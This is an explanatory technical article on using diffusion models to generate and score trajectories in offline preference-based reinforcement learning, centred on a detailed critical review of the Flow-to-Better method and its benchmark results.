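# Diffusion models for generating and scoring trajectories in preference-based reinforcement learning

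## What problem are diffusion models meant to solve in preference-based reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. At each step the agent observes a state, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. Training searches for the policy $\pi$, the agent's rule for choosing actions, that has the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards $r$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) writes the expected return as $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)]$, where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$.

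Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) learns a policy from human comparisons of behavior, which helps with the many tasks for which nobody knows how to write a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula could let the agent earn a high reward without doing the task. A person who can't write that formula can still watch two attempts and pick the better one. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, trained a neural network to predict their choices, and used its output as the reward while they collected more comparisons. They collected 700 comparisons per task for simulated robots, and each of their experiments with people took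 between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

In that set-up the agent keeps acting in a simulator throughout, which offline PbRL does not require. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) took the pairs from existing recordings and trained the policy on the same recordings, so neither stage needed new actions in the environment. Offline PbRL starts with a few pairs of trajectories, each labelled to show which was better, and a separate dataset of many unlabelled trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a short piece of one. The usual method fits a reward model to the labelled pairs, uses it to predict a reward for every step of the unlabelled data, and runs an ordinary offline learning algorithm on the result.

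Since 2023, researchers have tried replacing parts of this pipeline with diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. They criticize the reward model because it has to assign a number to every step based on a judgment of the whole segment, and that judgment contains very little information about individual steps.

### One label, many rewards

Almost every reward model in the field rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one option a logistic function of the difference in scores. The score of a segment is the sum of its predicted rewards. For two segments $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ and a reward network $\hat r_\psi$ with parameters $\psi$,

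$$P_\psi[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s_t^1,a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s_t^0,a_t^0)}.$$

The label $y$ is 1 if the person preferred $\sigma^1$, 0 if the person preferred $\sigma^0$, and 0.5 for a tie. Training minimises the cross-entropy between label and prediction,

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\sigma^0,\sigma^1,y)}\big[\,y \log P_\psi[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] + (1-y)\log P_\psi[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1]\,\big].$$

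A network trained this way is a discriminative reward model. It learns to distinguish preferred trajectories from rejected ones, and the score it computes to do so is then used as the reward.

Only the sums enter the formula. Suppose a person compares two three-step segments of a robot arm. In segment A the arm reaches for a cube, grasps it and lifts it. In segment B it drifts sideways, knocks the cube and stops. The person prefers A. Here are three reward functions that a network might learn from this label:

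| Reward function | Reach | Grasp | Lift | Drift | Knock | Stop | Sum A − Sum B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even credit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Lift only | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reach only | 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All three give a difference of 2, so each predicts a preference for A of $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$ and has a loss of about 0.13. The label therefore can't be used to choose among them. But policy optimisation uses the individual rewards, which differ greatly across the three. Under "reach only", the best behaviour is to reach repeatedly and never touch the cube.

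More labels help, but slowly. Suppose the person now compares reach-grasp-lift with reach-stop-stop and again prefers the lift. "Reach only" scores these 2 and 4, which predicts the wrong winner, so it is ruled out. "Even credit" scores them 3 and 1, and "lift only" scores them 2 and 0, so those two remain tied. Working out which steps led to the preference is the credit-assignment problem, a large part of why PbRL needs so many labels. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction when the segments have equal length, and Christiano and colleagues removed this ambiguity by normalising the rewards.

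The plain sum of rewards is also doubtful, because people do not weigh every moment equally. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preference Transformer* that viewers respond to remarkable moments, such as a fall, and that earlier events affect how they judge later ones. Their reward model uses a weighted sum, $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$, where the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the segment up to step $t$ and the weight $w_t$ depends on the entire segment. In four mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, policies trained on this reward averaged 49.4 on a scale where an expert scores 100. Policies trained on an ordinary reward network averaged 20.2 with the same human labels, and those trained on the true reward averaged 58.8. On robot-arm tasks the gain was small, with a success rate of 74.7% against 72.8% for the ordinary network.

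A better discriminative model can therefore already recover much of what is lost to poor credit assignment, at least in mazes. A diffusion model that handles whole trajectories can instead use a person's labels at the trajectory level, as they were given, without first dividing them into steps.

### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and then creates new data by removing noise from pure noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version on which most later work builds. Start with a data point $x_0$, which can be an image or the list of numbers that make up a trajectory. Noising mixes it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ in $K$ small steps. A shortcut gives the result after any number of steps $k$ at once:

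$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon .$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 on a fixed schedule. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, after which less than one per cent of the original signal's amplitude remains.

Training is then a guessing exercise. Pick a data point, a random step $k$ and some noise, build $x_k$, and have a network $\epsilon_\theta$ predict the noise from $x_k$ and $k$. The loss is the average denoising error, the squared difference between true and predicted noise:

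$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{k,x_0,\epsilon}\big[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_k,k)\|^2\big].$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training the network to predict noise as plain supervised regression. It cautions that a noisy point does not determine the exact noise in it, so the network learns the average noise consistent with that point. Even a perfect model therefore leaves some denoising error, which matters when the error is used as a score. The network can also predict the clean data instead of the noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats the two as mathematically equivalent, although Ho and colleagues got worse images from predicting clean data early in their experiments.

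To generate something new, draw $x_K$ from pure noise and work backwards. Each step subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise $z$:

$$x_{k-1} = \frac{x_k - c_k\,\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k)}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}} + \sigma_k z ,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the single-step counterpart of $\bar\alpha_k$ and $\sigma_k$ sets the amount of fresh noise. The fraction of the predicted noise to subtract is $c_k=(1-\alpha_k)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}$. After $K$ rounds the result resembles a sample from the training data.

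Resembling the training data is not enough if most of that data is mediocre, as recorded behaviour often is. The model needs a handle that pulls samples towards a condition $y$: a class of image, a high return, perhaps "preferred". Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, provide one. During training they blank out the condition at random, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with $y$ and with an empty condition $\varnothing$. During sampling they exaggerate the difference between the two predictions:

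$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k) + \omega\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_k,y,k) - \epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)\big).$$

With $\omega = 0$ the condition has no effect, and with $\omega = 1$ sampling is ordinary conditional sampling. Above 1, the formula extrapolates. For example, if the network predicts 0.3 for some coordinate without the condition and 0.5 with it, $\omega = 2$ gives 0.7. Ho and Salimans use a weight $w = \omega - 1$, so different papers can report the same guidance strength with numbers that differ by one. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that strong guidance makes samples match the condition more closely but also makes them less diverse.

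### Diffusion models as planners

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) applied diffusion models to trajectories. Its system, Diffuser, represents a future trajectory as a grid with one column per time step, each holding the state and the action, and denoises all columns together. Earlier learned planners predicted one step at a time and accumulated errors. To guide plans towards high return, Janner and colleagues train a separate network $\mathcal{J}$ that predicts a trajectory's total reward from its noisy version. At each denoising step, they shift the mean $\mu$ of the next sample to $\mu + c\,\Sigma\nabla\mathcal{J}(\mu)$, in the direction that raises the predicted return, where $\Sigma$ is the variance of that step and $c$ sets the strength of the shift. They also overwrite the first state of the plan with the agent's actual state.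 The agent takes the first planned action, observes the resulting state, and plans again.

Diffuser's results depended on the task. In mazes with a reward only at the goal, it filled in a path between a fixed start and finish and scored 119.5 on average, compared with 47.0 for the best conventional offline method in the comparison. On simulated running and hopping, it averaged 77.5, about the same as conventional methods that averaged 77.0 and 77.6.

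*Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Decision Diffuser, which drops the separate return predictor. Its condition $y$ is the trajectory's return, rescaled to between 0 and 1. At run time the user requests a return of 1, and classifier-free guidance steers sampling toward it. The model generates only states, because action sequences tend to be jagged and hard to predict. A second, small network, the inverse dynamics model, predicts the action that leads from one planned state to the next. Ajay and colleagues also reduce the random noise during sampling, which favours the more typical trajectories for the requested return.

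Ajay and colleagues report an average of 81.8 on the running and hopping tasks, against 75.3 for Diffuser. That margin is uncertain because Janner and colleagues reported an average of 77.5 for Diffuser. Most of the discrepancy comes from one hopping dataset, where Janner and colleagues reported 74.3 and Ajay and colleagues reported 58.5. When Ajay and colleagues added guidance alone to a model that still generated actions, scores rose on two hopping datasets but fell from 96.8 to 76.5 on a third. With guidance and a model that generated only states, the third score rose to 100.

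Diffuser trains its return predictor on recorded rewards, and Decision Diffuser needs the return of every training trajectory, but offline PbRL datasets contain neither rewards nor returns. One remedy is to fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to the preference labels and sum its outputs to estimate each trajectory's return. The reward model's errors then carry over to the planner, though the planner depends on summed rewards, which the labels determine better than the rewards of single steps. The other remedy is to replace the return with information that comparisons supply directly, such as which of two trajectories was preferred.

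### Generator, scorer and policy

Researchers have put diffusion models to three quite different uses in PbRL, and the credit-assignment problem takes a different form in each.

A generator produces trajectories that the agent can follow, as with a diffusion planner like Diffuser, or that can become training data for a simpler policy. Flow-to-Better (2023) takes the second approach, training a policy to imitate the improved trajectories it generates. A generator doesn't need a reward for each step, but it does need some signal about which whole trajectories are better, and it must turn that signal into behaviour that the environment's physics allows.

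A diffusion model can also be used to score behaviour rather than generate it. The user gives the model a state and an action, adds noise, measures the denoising error, and converts that error into a reward for an ordinary offline algorithm. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose this method in *DPR* because they consider existing reward networks too weak to model preferences. The scorer must still assign a reward to each step, so the whole credit assignment problem remains. Any advantage must come from how the diffusion model generalises from the labels.

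A diffusion policy generates the next action, or a short run of actions, from the current state. In *Diffusion Model for Planning*, Ubukata, Li and Tei (2024) contrast Diffuser with Diffusion-QL, a diffusion policy that imitates the data and is guided by learned action values. Such policies can represent several good actions in one state, where a standard Gaussian policy would average them. Pang and colleagues note that diffusion policies usually need less computation than models of whole trajectories. Training a policy directly on comparisons avoids an explicit reward, but the training method must still determine which of the policy's actions to make more likely.

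The best argument that diffusion models can reduce the number of labels needed is that they can learn from unlabelled data. In the usual pipeline, the reward model learns only from the labelled pairs, a few hundred segments, and the large unlabelled dataset isn't used until policy training begins. A diffusion model can learn from the large dataset what plausible movement looks like, so the labels are needed only to learn which of those movements people prefer. *Generative Models* adds an argument for generative methods in general, which is that a classifier can ignore most of its input and still get the label right, whereas a conditional generative model has to account for the whole input.

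However, training a model directly to tell better trajectories from worse ones may work better than deriving a scorer from a generative model. Ho and Salimans cite earlier findings by Grandvalet and Bengio that discriminative models generally outperform classifiers derived from generative models, even on artificial data that fits the generative model exactly. This concern applies most directly to diffusion models used as scorers, and less to those used as generators, which produce trajectories rather than compare them.

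### Labels, environment steps and computation

"Sample efficiency" can refer to three separate quantities, and a method can reduce one while requiring a lot of another. In most of reinforcement learning, the samples are environment steps; when Xu and colleagues call deep reinforcement learning sample-inefficient, they mean that it needs many interactions with the environment. Offline PbRL uses no environment interactions during training, whichever reward model it uses, so diffusion cannot reduce their number further.

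Diffusion models need a lot of computation to generate samples. A conventional policy produces an action with one pass through a network, while the original diffusion models for images needed 1,000 passes for one sample. Janner and colleagues list slow planning as a limitation of Diffuser. They found that starting each plan from the previous one let Diffuser use a tenth of the usual denoising steps with little loss in performance on the task they tested.

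Preference labels are the part of offline PbRL that takes human effort. "Sample efficiency" in this setting should therefore mean label efficiency, or how good a policy becomes for a given number of preference labels. If a diffusion method outperforms a reward model when both use the same 500 labels, it is more label-efficient at 500. The stronger claim that it needs fewer labels requires an experiment that varies the number of labels and finds how many each method needs to reach the same performance.

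The choice of pairs matters as well as their number. Shin and colleagues trained several reward models and requested labels for the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In a small maze, this reached 93.5% of the performance obtained with the true reward, compared with 78.2% for the same number of randomly chosen pairs. They started with five labelled pairs and added one per round. A diffusion method that beats a reward model trained on random pairs may therefore not beat one trained on well-chosen pairs.

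### Benchmarks and baselines

Most experiments use D4RL, a collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. Its best-known tasks are Gym-MuJoCo locomotion, in which simulated bodies named HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D must run or hop; AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze; and Franka Kitchen, in which a robot arm opens the microwave and moves objects. Dataset names such as "medium" and "medium-expert" indicate how skilled the recorded policies were. The normalised score puts a random policy at 0 and an expert policy at 100, so a policy that outperforms the expert can exceed 100. Adroit tests fine manipulation with a simulated robotic hand. Meta-World is a suite of robot-arm tasks such as Hammer, Sweep-Into and Button Press.

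Some of these tasks are poor tests of a learned reward. Shin and colleagues replaced every reward in several D4RL datasets with the dataset's average, which removes all information about what is good, and trained policies as usual. The return rose from 1,152 to 1,193 on Hopper's medium dataset and fell only slightly on HalfCheetah's, from 4,096 to 3,984. On a medium-sized maze it fell from 134.6 to 30.5, as it should when a task depends on the reward. When the recorded behaviour is decent and fairly uniform, the learning algorithm can do well by copying it, so a high Hopper score is weak evidence for a good reward. A bad reward can still lower the score, however. On one Hopper dataset, a policy trained with Kim and colleagues' ordinary reward network, which was learned from human labels, scored 11.6, compared with 83.1 for the true reward.

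The labels often come from a scripted teacher, a program that prefers whichever segment has the higher true return. Scripted teachers are free and consistent, but unlike people, they judge by exactly the unweighted sum that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Kim and colleagues compared scripted labels with their own and found high rates of disagreement on every task, partly because the script didn't account for context such as which way the robot was heading. On some easy tasks, the older reward models did better with scripted labels than with human ones, so testing with scripted labels can overstate how well those models work. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) make scripted teachers err in more realistic ways, such as confusing segments that look alike. With these errors, a leading method for filtering out bad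 labels usually did worse than methods with no filter.

The final stage, policy learning, commonly uses Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that estimates the value of actions using only those that appear in the data. Keeping IQL fixed and changing only the reward allows a fair comparison of reward models. The simplest is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which maps one state and action to one number and is trained on the Bradley-Terry loss. Preference Transformer, from Kim and colleagues, uses the history of states and actions to compute rewards and weights them by importance. Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL), from Shin and colleagues, trains several reward models and chooses which preference questions to ask.

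Two other baselines, OPPO (Offline Preference-guided Policy Optimization) and IPL (Inverse Preference Learning), use neither a reward model nor diffusion. OPPO fits the policy directly to the preference data, while IPL uses the preference labels to train a value function, which estimates long-term return. These baselines are important controls because, if either does as well as a diffusion method, the diffusion method's gain over methods that use a reward model may come from leaving that model out, and diffusion may have added only computation.

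## How can a diffusion model turn a poor trajectory into a preferred one?

Flow-to-Better (FTB) uses a diffusion model to generate a better trajectory from a worse one. The model is conditioned on a whole recorded trajectory, rather than on a requested return as in Decision Diffuser, and denoises random noise into a new trajectory that people should prefer to the recorded one. A simple policy then imitates the generated trajectories. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Flow to Better*, designed the method to avoid learning values from per-step rewards, since errors in those rewards can mislead the policy. Despite its name, FTB uses an ordinary diffusion model, not flow matching, a related technique that trains a vector field to carry samples from one distribution to another.

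FTB uses the preference labels to rank the unlabelled trajectories and builds its training pairs from that ranking, a step that Zhang and colleagues call Preference Augmentation. Training on the labelled pairs alone, with the rejected trajectory $\tau^-$ as the condition and the preferred trajectory $\tau^+$ as the target, would be more direct but would give the model very little data. Zhang and colleagues used only 15 labelled pairs for each D4RL task and 30 for each Meta-World task. The gap in quality also varies between labelled pairs, from a winner that is barely better than the loser to a long run that beats an immediate fall, so the model would not learn consistently how much to improve a trajectory.

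### Ranking the unlabelled data

A score model $S_\psi$ ranks trajectories by assigning each whole trajectory one number. It learns from the labelled pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula, with $S_\psi(\tau)$ in place of the summed rewards.

For $S_\psi$, Zhang and colleagues tried a Transformer, which processes the trajectory as a sequence, and an MLP, which scores each step and sums the scores, so that $S_\psi(\tau)=\sum_t \hat r_\psi(s_t,a_t)$. Both were accurate when labels were plentiful, but the MLP did better with few labels, so they chose it. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise found MLP reward models more stable than Transformer ones in offline PbRL.

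FTB then scores every unlabelled trajectory and uses k-means clustering to group the trajectories by score into $N$ blocks (20 by default), from $B_1$ (the worst) to $B_N$ (the best). K-means keeps the spread of scores within each block small, but one block may hold many more trajectories than another.

### Learning to generate the next block

Each training example pairs a random trajectory from one block with a random trajectory from the block above. FTB adds noise to the better one and trains a network to predict that noise, with the worse one as the condition:

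$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\tau^+_k,\,c,\,k)\|^2\big],\qquad \tau^-\in B_i,\;\; \tau^+\in B_{i+1}.$$

Here $\tau^+_k$ is the better trajectory after $k$ noising steps. The condition $c$ is $\tau^-$, randomly replaced at times by the empty condition $\varnothing$, as classifier-free guidance requires. Pairing trajectories only from neighbouring blocks keeps the quality gap roughly constant across pairs. Every block also has equal weight in the sum, so training uses each trajectory in a sparse block more often than each one in a crowded block, which helps if the best behaviour is rare.

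The model generates the states and actions for the whole episode at once. A small convolutional network first compresses the worse trajectory, and the denoising network attends to the result, so any part of the new trajectory can depend on any part of the old one. Zhang and colleagues chose a diffusion model because many different trajectories can be better than the same poor one, and a model that predicted a single trajectory would blend them.

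### Repeated improvement

Once the model is ready, FTB picks the highest-scoring recorded trajectories, 300 on D4RL and 100 on Meta-World, and runs them through the model repeatedly. If the lowest-scoring trajectory chosen lies in block $i$, FTB runs $N-i$ rounds, enough to move that trajectory to the top block at one block per round.

Suppose there are 20 blocks and the weakest chosen trajectory is a hopping run in block 17 with a score of 200. It gets three rounds:

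1. The model starts from random noise and takes 1,000 denoising steps, with the original run as the condition and a mild guidance strength of $\omega=1.2$. The result hops for longer, scores 216 and falls in block 18. The ratio of new score to old is 1.08, above the threshold of 1.05 that FTB uses on D4RL, so the new run joins the pool and becomes the next condition.
2. The next attempt scores 221. That is only 1.02 times 216, so FTB discards it and keeps the run from block 18 as the condition.
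3. With fresh noise, the model produces a run that scores 232, or 1.07 times 216. This one lies in block 19 and joins the pool.

The pool now holds the original and two improved versions. After repeating this for all 300 trajectories, FTB keeps the 300 highest-scoring trajectories in the pool and trains the policy on them by behavioural cloning, which adjusts a small network until its action in each state is close to the one in the trajectories. The slow diffusion model therefore runs only before deployment, whereas a planner such as Diffuser also runs its diffusion model during deployment.

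A trajectory that starts in block 20 goes through the same three rounds, but training never used a trajectory from that block as a condition, so any improvement there is extrapolation.

A weakness of the filter is that it compares scores by their ratio, which changes if a constant is added to every trajectory's score, even though the preferences predicted by the Bradley-Terry model stay the same. An increase of 8 passes the 1.05 test from a score of 100 but fails it from 200. With negative scores, the test would accept worse trajectories, since −110 divided by −100 is 1.1. The published algorithm has no step that sets the zero point, and Zhang and colleagues give no results for other thresholds on D4RL, so it is hard to tell how much the filter contributes.

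### How good are the generated trajectories?

Since the labels came from a scripted teacher, Zhang and colleagues could check the improvement against the true return. They applied the true reward function to every generated state and action and compared the totals with those of the recorded trajectories that the model started from. The three datasets below are all "medium-replay" datasets, which contain a partly trained policy's practice runs and so mix good and bad behaviour.

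| Dataset | Mean return before | Mean return after | Best return before | Best return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,441 | 3,079 | 3,189 | 3,295 |
| Walker2D | 1,919 | 3,950 | 4,126 | 4,321 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,858 | 4,761 | 4,981 | 5,219 |

The mean return more than doubled on Hopper and Walker2D and rose by two thirds on HalfCheetah, while the best return rose by only 3% to 5%. In all three cases, the mean return of the generated trajectories was about 96% of the best return among the starting ones. FTB therefore mainly makes ordinary trajectories about as good as the best recorded ones, and improves only slightly on the best.

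These returns are for generated trajectories, so a model could inflate them by generating states that the robot could never reach. This does not seem to be a large problem, because policies trained on the trajectories earned raw returns of about 2,900, 3,630 and 4,490 in the simulator (converted from normalised scores), which is 92% to 94% of the generated averages.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the generated trajectories follow the simulator's physics. They gave each generated state and action to the simulator and measured the difference between its next state and the generated one. The error stayed low and fairly even across the 1,000 steps. Because each check restarts from the generated state, the test does not establish that playing the generated actions in order, without correction, would reproduce the trajectory. Behavioural cloning can work without that guarantee, since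 it needs only a good action for each state.

The measure of novelty was the distance from each generated trajectory to the nearest recorded one. These distances were much larger and more varied than those of recorded trajectories with a little Gaussian noise added. However, this measure can overstate the novelty of full-length trajectories. A hopping run that starts half a stride late can be far from every recorded run when compared step by step, even if it contains no new behaviour.

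If the generated trajectories mostly match the best recorded ones, finding and imitating those recordings would take less computation. Zhang and colleagues report results for imitating the best tenth of the data, ranked by true return. This method averaged 49.5 on the three medium-replay datasets, compared with 69.0 for FTB. On the three medium-expert datasets, where half of the data comes from an expert, it averaged 103.3 and FTB averaged 101.9. Generation seems to help when good behaviour is scarce, perhaps partly because it supplies more good data to copy.

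The evaluation lacks a control that clones the 300 recorded trajectories the score model ranks highest, without generating new ones. This control would isolate the diffusion model's contribution. It matters even more on Meta-World, where each dataset contains 100 expert trajectories and FTB selects the top 100. If the score model ranked the expert trajectories first, FTB would already have a set of expert demonstrations before using the diffusion model.

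### Does the source trajectory matter?

In FTB's training pairs, any trajectory in block 12 can have any trajectory in block 13 as its target, so the source provides no information about the target except its block. A perfectly trained model would therefore use the source only as an indication of quality level and generate a typical member of the next block. The pairs do not teach it to find and repair the flaws in a particular trajectory. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how closely each output resembles its own source, so it is unclear how much of the source the model keeps in practice.

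A later method pairs trajectories by similarity as well as quality. Krieger, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Transport Flows for Offline Conservative Trajectory Refinement*, compress each trajectory into a short list of numbers and look among its three nearest neighbours for one with a higher recorded return. Flow matching then trains a vector field that leads from the first trajectory to the second. The user can follow the field only partway to make a smaller change. The method needs recorded returns, so it isn't a PbRL method as it stands, but a score model like FTB's could supply the ranking.

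The better trajectory in each pair needed to be close to the worse one. With this requirement, the average predicted return rose by 69 on AntMaze and by 1,180 on the locomotion data. When Krieger and colleagues removed it, the average fell by 11 and 211, respectively. These figures come from a network trained to predict returns, not from running a policy, so they are weaker evidence than FTB's scores in the simulator.

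Distant pairs probably don't cause the same failure in FTB, which uses them routinely. The vector field starts from the source trajectory and adds no randomness, so each source has only one output. If a source's possible targets are scattered, the output is near their average, and the average of several good gaits may not be a gait. FTB starts from random noise, so it can produce one of the targets instead of a blend.

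*GTA* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) keeps part of the source trajectory without needing paired trajectories. It adds only some noise to a recorded trajectory, then denoises it towards a somewhat higher return. A little noise leaves most of the original intact, and more noise gives the model greater freedom to change it. GTA sets the target by multiplying the trajectory's own return by a chosen factor, because requesting a far higher return can harm the result. FTB's one-block steps also avoid requesting too large an increase. GTA needs recorded returns, so a PbRL version would have to estimate them from preferences.

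### Scoring trajectories and scoring steps

The case for FTB rests on the claim that a trajectory's score is easier to learn than the reward of each step. Zhang and colleagues contrast their score model with the reward models of earlier work, but the version they use, the MLP that adds up per-step numbers, is itself such a model. FTB differs from the usual pipeline in using only the sum, rather than giving the individual numbers to a reinforcement learning algorithm.

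FTB thus still depends on a discriminative reward model to rank the data, form the training pairs, select the trajectories to improve and filter the results. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists it among the methods with explicit reward modelling. *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* (2024) goes further by learning to improve trajectories without a score.

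Using only the sum can still help, because errors on single steps partly cancel. Suppose one trajectory is better than another by 0.1 per step on average, and the model's error on each step is random with a standard deviation of 1. Comparing one step from each trajectory identifies the better trajectory about 53% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, the true difference grows to 100 while the standard deviation of the error in that difference grows to about 45, so comparing the sums identifies the better trajectory about 99% of the time.

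The errors cancel only if they are independent from step to step, which is unlikely for a neural network. If a model assigns too much reward to leaning forward, it does so every time the robot leans forward, and the errors add up. The "reach only" reward function in the robot-arm example misranked a pair this way.

Zhang and colleagues tested the claim by comparing learned values with true ones on unlabelled data. A correlation of 1 means the learned values match the true ones exactly except for scale.

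| Task | Correlation of per-step rewards | Correlation of trajectory scores |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Assembly | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Button Press | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Drawer Open | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Plate Slide | 0.70 | 0.86 |
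| Sweep-Into | 0.45 | 0.73 |

On locomotion tasks, the trajectory scores are clearly better than the per-step rewards and nearly perfect. On the robot-arm tasks, the advantage is smaller and less regular. The trajectory score does slightly worse than the per-step reward on Button Press, and the two tie on Drawer Open. These results come from Zhang and colleagues' own figures, and they contradict the paper's statement that the further tasks support its conclusion "without exception".

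The correlations also don't explain how well the policies did. Hopper had the most accurate per-step rewards of all ten tasks, with a correlation of 0.94, but IQL scored only 20.8 there with a learned reward, compared with 97.4 with the true reward. This was by far its largest loss on the locomotion tasks. A correlation averages over recorded steps, but a good policy depends on ranking the actions available in each state correctly, and a few badly overrated steps can lead it to choose the wrong ones.

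Better training of the reward model removed most of that loss. OPRL, which uses several reward models, scored 86.2 on the same Hopper dataset, close to FTB's 89.6. This dataset may also be unusual. Luu and colleagues found that scripted labels, even in large quantities, remained ineffective on it across their baselines, and used human labels instead.

FTB itself shows a similar mismatch on the robot-arm tasks. It succeeded every time on Button Press, where its trajectory scores were least accurate, but in only 2% of attempts on Assembly, where they were most accurate among the arm tasks. Since the datasets mix expert, mediocre and random behaviour, a rough ranking may be enough to find good examples of pressing a button. Inaccurate scores probably don't explain the failures on Assembly, because imitating the tenth of the data with the highest true return also succeeded in only 2% of attempts.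 The cause may instead be the precision needed to place a nut on a peg.

### Sensitivity to blocks, network size and data

More blocks make each improvement smaller and increase the number of rounds. On Hopper's medium-replay dataset, FTB scored 74.4 with 10 blocks, 89.6 with 20 and 92.8 with 30. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as robust to this setting. The scores at 20 and 30 blocks support that description, but the 15-point drop from 20 blocks to 10 is larger than the gap between FTB and several of its competitors. On Meta-World's Plate Slide task, the success rate was 44% with 3 blocks, 51% with 5 and 52% with 10. The main result for that task matches the 5-block run, so the default of 20 does not seem to apply to Meta-World.

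The size of the diffusion model made little difference on Hopper. The full model scored 89.6, a shallower network 86.9 and a narrower one 88.7, and these differences are within the variation between runs. On Plate Slide, success fell from 51% to 41% with the shallower network and to 43% with the narrower one. The size of the drop with the shallower network is uncertain because its results had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

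The data matter more, because FTB learns from differences between blocks. If all the recorded behaviour is alike, even the top block is little better than the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three Hopper datasets from NeoRL, a benchmark whose recordings cover a narrower range of behaviour than D4RL's.

| NeoRL dataset | Cloning all data | TD3+BC, true reward | IQL, learned reward | FTB |
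|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15.1 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 17.6 |
| Medium | 51.3 | 70.3 | 30.9 | 67.4 |
| High | 43.1 | 75.3 | 42.6 | 49.7 |
| Average | 36.5 | 53.8 | 30.2 | 44.9 |

TD3+BC is an offline algorithm that learns the value of actions while keeping the policy close to the recorded ones. With the true reward, TD3+BC beat FTB by 9 points on average and by 26 on the dataset from the most skilled policy. FTB beat the only other method in the comparison that learned from preferences, IQL with a learned reward. FTB's scores varied widely on the medium and high datasets, with standard deviations of 23 and 22 over five runs, so its 7-point lead over plain cloning on the high dataset could easily be due to chance.

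FTB therefore needs recordings that vary in quality, with enough good behaviour to serve as a target and enough poor behaviour to leave room for improvement. On D4RL, FTB's largest gains over imitating the best recordings came from the medium-replay datasets, which fit that description well.

### Extra data for ordinary offline learning

Zhang and colleagues also used the diffusion model to add data for algorithms that use the true reward. This version uses no preference labels and forms the blocks from true returns instead of learned scores. The model also generates rewards along with states and actions. They used it to refine the 100 best trajectories for five rounds, then added the results of the last round to the original data.

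They compared this with SynthER, the method of *Synthetic Experience Replay* (2023), whose diffusion model generates single steps that resemble the dataset as a whole, with no attempt to make them better. Averaged over six locomotion datasets, the scores were:

| Algorithm | Original data | With SynthER | With FTB's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 82.8 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| IQL | 89.7 | 90.4 | 90.2 |

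With TD3+BC, FTB's model gave a clear gain. More than half of that gain came from Hopper's medium-replay dataset, where the score rose from 64.4 to 80.2. With IQL, neither kind of extra data made much difference, and SynthER scored very slightly higher.

It is hard to show that SynthER is useful on full D4RL datasets. *Synthetic Experience Replay* reports that it only matches the original performance on most locomotion datasets, because they are already large. SynthER improved performance when datasets were small, and when TD3+BC used larger policy and value networks, which raised its locomotion average from 59.0 to 65.9. Zhang and colleagues tested neither small datasets nor larger networks.

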